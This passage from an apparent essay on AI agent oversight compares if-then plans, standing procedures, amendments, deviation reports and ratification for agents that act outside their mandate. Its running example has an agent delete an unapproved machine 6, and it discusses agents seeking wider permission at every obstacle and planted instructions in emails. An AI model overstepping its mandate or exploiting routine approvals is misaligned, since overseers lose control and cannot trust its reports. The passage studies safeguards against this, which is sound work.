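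The example includes only the harm that the check prevents. A dated record can also help after an overreach that nobody stopped, by showing the company that it needs to restore a backup or restrict the agent. Since keeping a record takes little effort, it may be justified even for actions where stopping the agent to check would delay the work too much.

A company has to decide in advance which types of action need the check, because the check is meant to prevent harm. The company also shouldn't leave the decision to the agent, since the agents that Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested were about as willing to act on shared systems as on isolated ones.

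### How to change a plan without hiding the change

Much of the burden of commitment comes from treating a plan and a mandate as the same thing. The plan is how the agent intends to do the work, and the agent can revise it freely as long as every step stays within the mandate. Only the principal can widen the mandate. For example, an agent can change the order in which it stops the programs on machine 1, but it needs new permission to delete machine 5.

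Researchers have developed several ways to handle changes openly, and a company could combine them with ratification. The table applies each one to the missing machines, using invented wording.

| Method | When somebody writes it | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| If-then plan | Before the task | User: "If the inventory lists a new name for a machine, delete it under that name. Otherwise stop." |
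| Standing procedure | Before any task | Company: "If you cannot find a target, report it. Never choose a substitute." |
| Dated amendment | During the task, before the action | User, 10:20: "Delete machine 5 as well." |
| Deviation report | After the action | Agent, 10:30: "You listed machines 1, 2 and 3. I could not find them and deleted machine 6 at 10:04. Nobody had approved this." |
| Ratification | After the report | User, 11:30: "I have read the report. Machine 6 can stay deleted, though I had not approved it." |

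If-then plans suit changes that people can foresee. In an adaptive clinical trial, investigators may change the design as data accumulate, for example by dropping a dose that does not work. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance on such trials requires investigators to plan these changes in advance.

*Trident* (2026) presents a similar method for agents. In its main example, a user asks an agent to deal with the requests in a caterer's email and pay the invoice. The agent can't know whom to pay until something has read the email, so a plan fixed beforehand can't complete the task. Trident starts with a rule that permits one payment of at most $5,000 and leaves the account to be filled in later from the company's own vendor records. The email can affect which approved vendor the agent pays, but it can't introduce a new account. Trident completed 54% to 74% of such tasks with planted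 instructions present, depending on the model.

The same design would work for the missing machines. The user would permit the agent to delete machine 1 under whatever name the company's inventory gives it, and software would look up the name. If the inventory had no entry, the agent would have no permission to delete anything else. A reviewer could later check the inventory as it stood at t0, without judging whether machine 5 was a sensible guess.

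Standing procedures cover gaps in the plan for a particular task. Lin and Green (2016), in *Standard Operating Procedures*, propose that research groups publish a set of default decisions and follow them whenever a study's own plan doesn't cover a situation. A company would have to write such defaults only once for all its agents. It would also have to keep every dated version. Otherwise, an overseer could add a convenient default after an incident and cite it as though it had always applied.

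Amendments deal with surprises that neither the plan nor the defaults cover. International guidelines for clinical trials require investigators to get approval before they depart from the protocol, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants or to change administrative details. A company could similarly let an agent disconnect a machine that is leaking data and report it at once. The company would have to define emergencies beforehand, or an overseer could describe almost any overreach as an emergency.

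Trident has two ways to widen an agent's permissions during a task. The user can approve one exact action, which the agent may then take once, or can request and confirm a new rule. Neither can exceed the limits that an administrator set before deployment.

Deviation reports are for changes that nobody approved in advance. In *Best Laid Plans* (2024), Willroth and Atherton provide a template in which researchers quote the original plan, describe what they did instead, explain when and why they changed it, and assess how the change affects the interpretation of the results. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Lakens recommends judging each deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. For example, replacing a planned measure that turned out not to work may make the test less severe but the conclusion more valid.

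This reasoning applies only partly to agents. A well-explained deviation can improve a scientific study, but an honest report about machine 6 does not give the agent permission it lacked at 10:04. An agent's report should therefore state separately whether the change affected only its plan or went outside its mandate, and someone else should check that statement. The user can still ratify the action, provided the report contains the facts that matter.

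### What if amendments become routine?

The easier it is to amend a mandate, the more likely people are to approve amendments without thinking. Claude Code's users already approve nearly all permission prompts, so an agent that asks for wider permission at every obstacle might get it nearly every time. An amendment made before an action authorizes it, so the log would show no overreach even though the mandate no longer restricted the agent. Hart and Moore found the same weakness in contracts that the parties can easily replace.

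A company could respond by making amendments cost something. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, offers a theoretical model of an agent whose plan has broken. The agent can repair the plan, write a new one, or abandon the goal, for instance by handing it to a person. Each changed action has a cost, σ, for people who relied on the old plan, including overseers who had approved it. Suppose a new plan would be worth G dollars more than a repaired one before counting this cost, and would change D₁ actions where the repair changes D₂. The agent should then keep the repaired plan if

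σ(D₁ − D₂) > G.

For example, if a new plan is worth $10 more than a repaired one but changes eight actions instead of two, the repaired plan is better if each changed action costs other people more than about $1.67.

Tewari shows that if writing a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep a worse old one is that other people depend on it. Language models are quickly reducing that effort, so a company that does nothing to discourage amendments should expect its agents to request many. The deterrent could be a delay, a limit on requests per task, or a review by a second person. Ambrus and Egorov's result on money-burning also supports using a deterrent, since it shows that a burden can be worth imposing even if it achieves nothing else. But if the deterrent is too strong, agents will persist with bad plans or give up on useful work.

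The structure of the task also affects how many steps an amendment reopens. In Tewari's model, a broken step forces the agent to recheck every step that depends on it. If a plan has n steps and R pairs in which one step depends on another, directly or indirectly, the failure of a random step affects 1 + R/n steps on average. Ten independent deletions have no such pairs, so a missing machine affects only its own deletion. In a chain of ten steps, each depending on the one before, R is 45 and the average is 5.5. A company can therefore keep amendments small by dividing work into independent tasks.

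Another response is to reduce the number of requests. If-then plans and standing procedures let an agent handle common surprises without asking anyone, which leaves people more attention for the rest. Trident also limits how far an agent can argue for wider permission. A separate model writes the rules without access to the agent's requests, and any request that reaches the user shows the exact action and labels untrusted text. With a person reviewing these requests, none of the attacks in Trident's tests succeeded. That result is encouraging about planted instructions, but it doesn't show how carefully a tired user would read a request after reviewing dozens of others.

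A company should publish the number of amendments alongside its overreach rate. If overreaches fall from 10 to 2 per 1,000 tasks while amendments rise from 50 to 300, the agents may be behaving better, or they may just be getting permission more easily. Someone who did not approve the amendments could review a random sample of them to find out which.

Routine approval weakens control over the agent more than it weakens the detection of relabeling. An overseer who carelessly approves the deletion of machine 5 at 10:20 still can't claim that the 10:00 instruction included it, as long as the record has a reliable timestamp. A vague amendment removes this protection. If the user replies "do whatever you need to" at 10:20, almost any later deletion will seem authorized, so an amendment has to be as specific as the mandate it changes.
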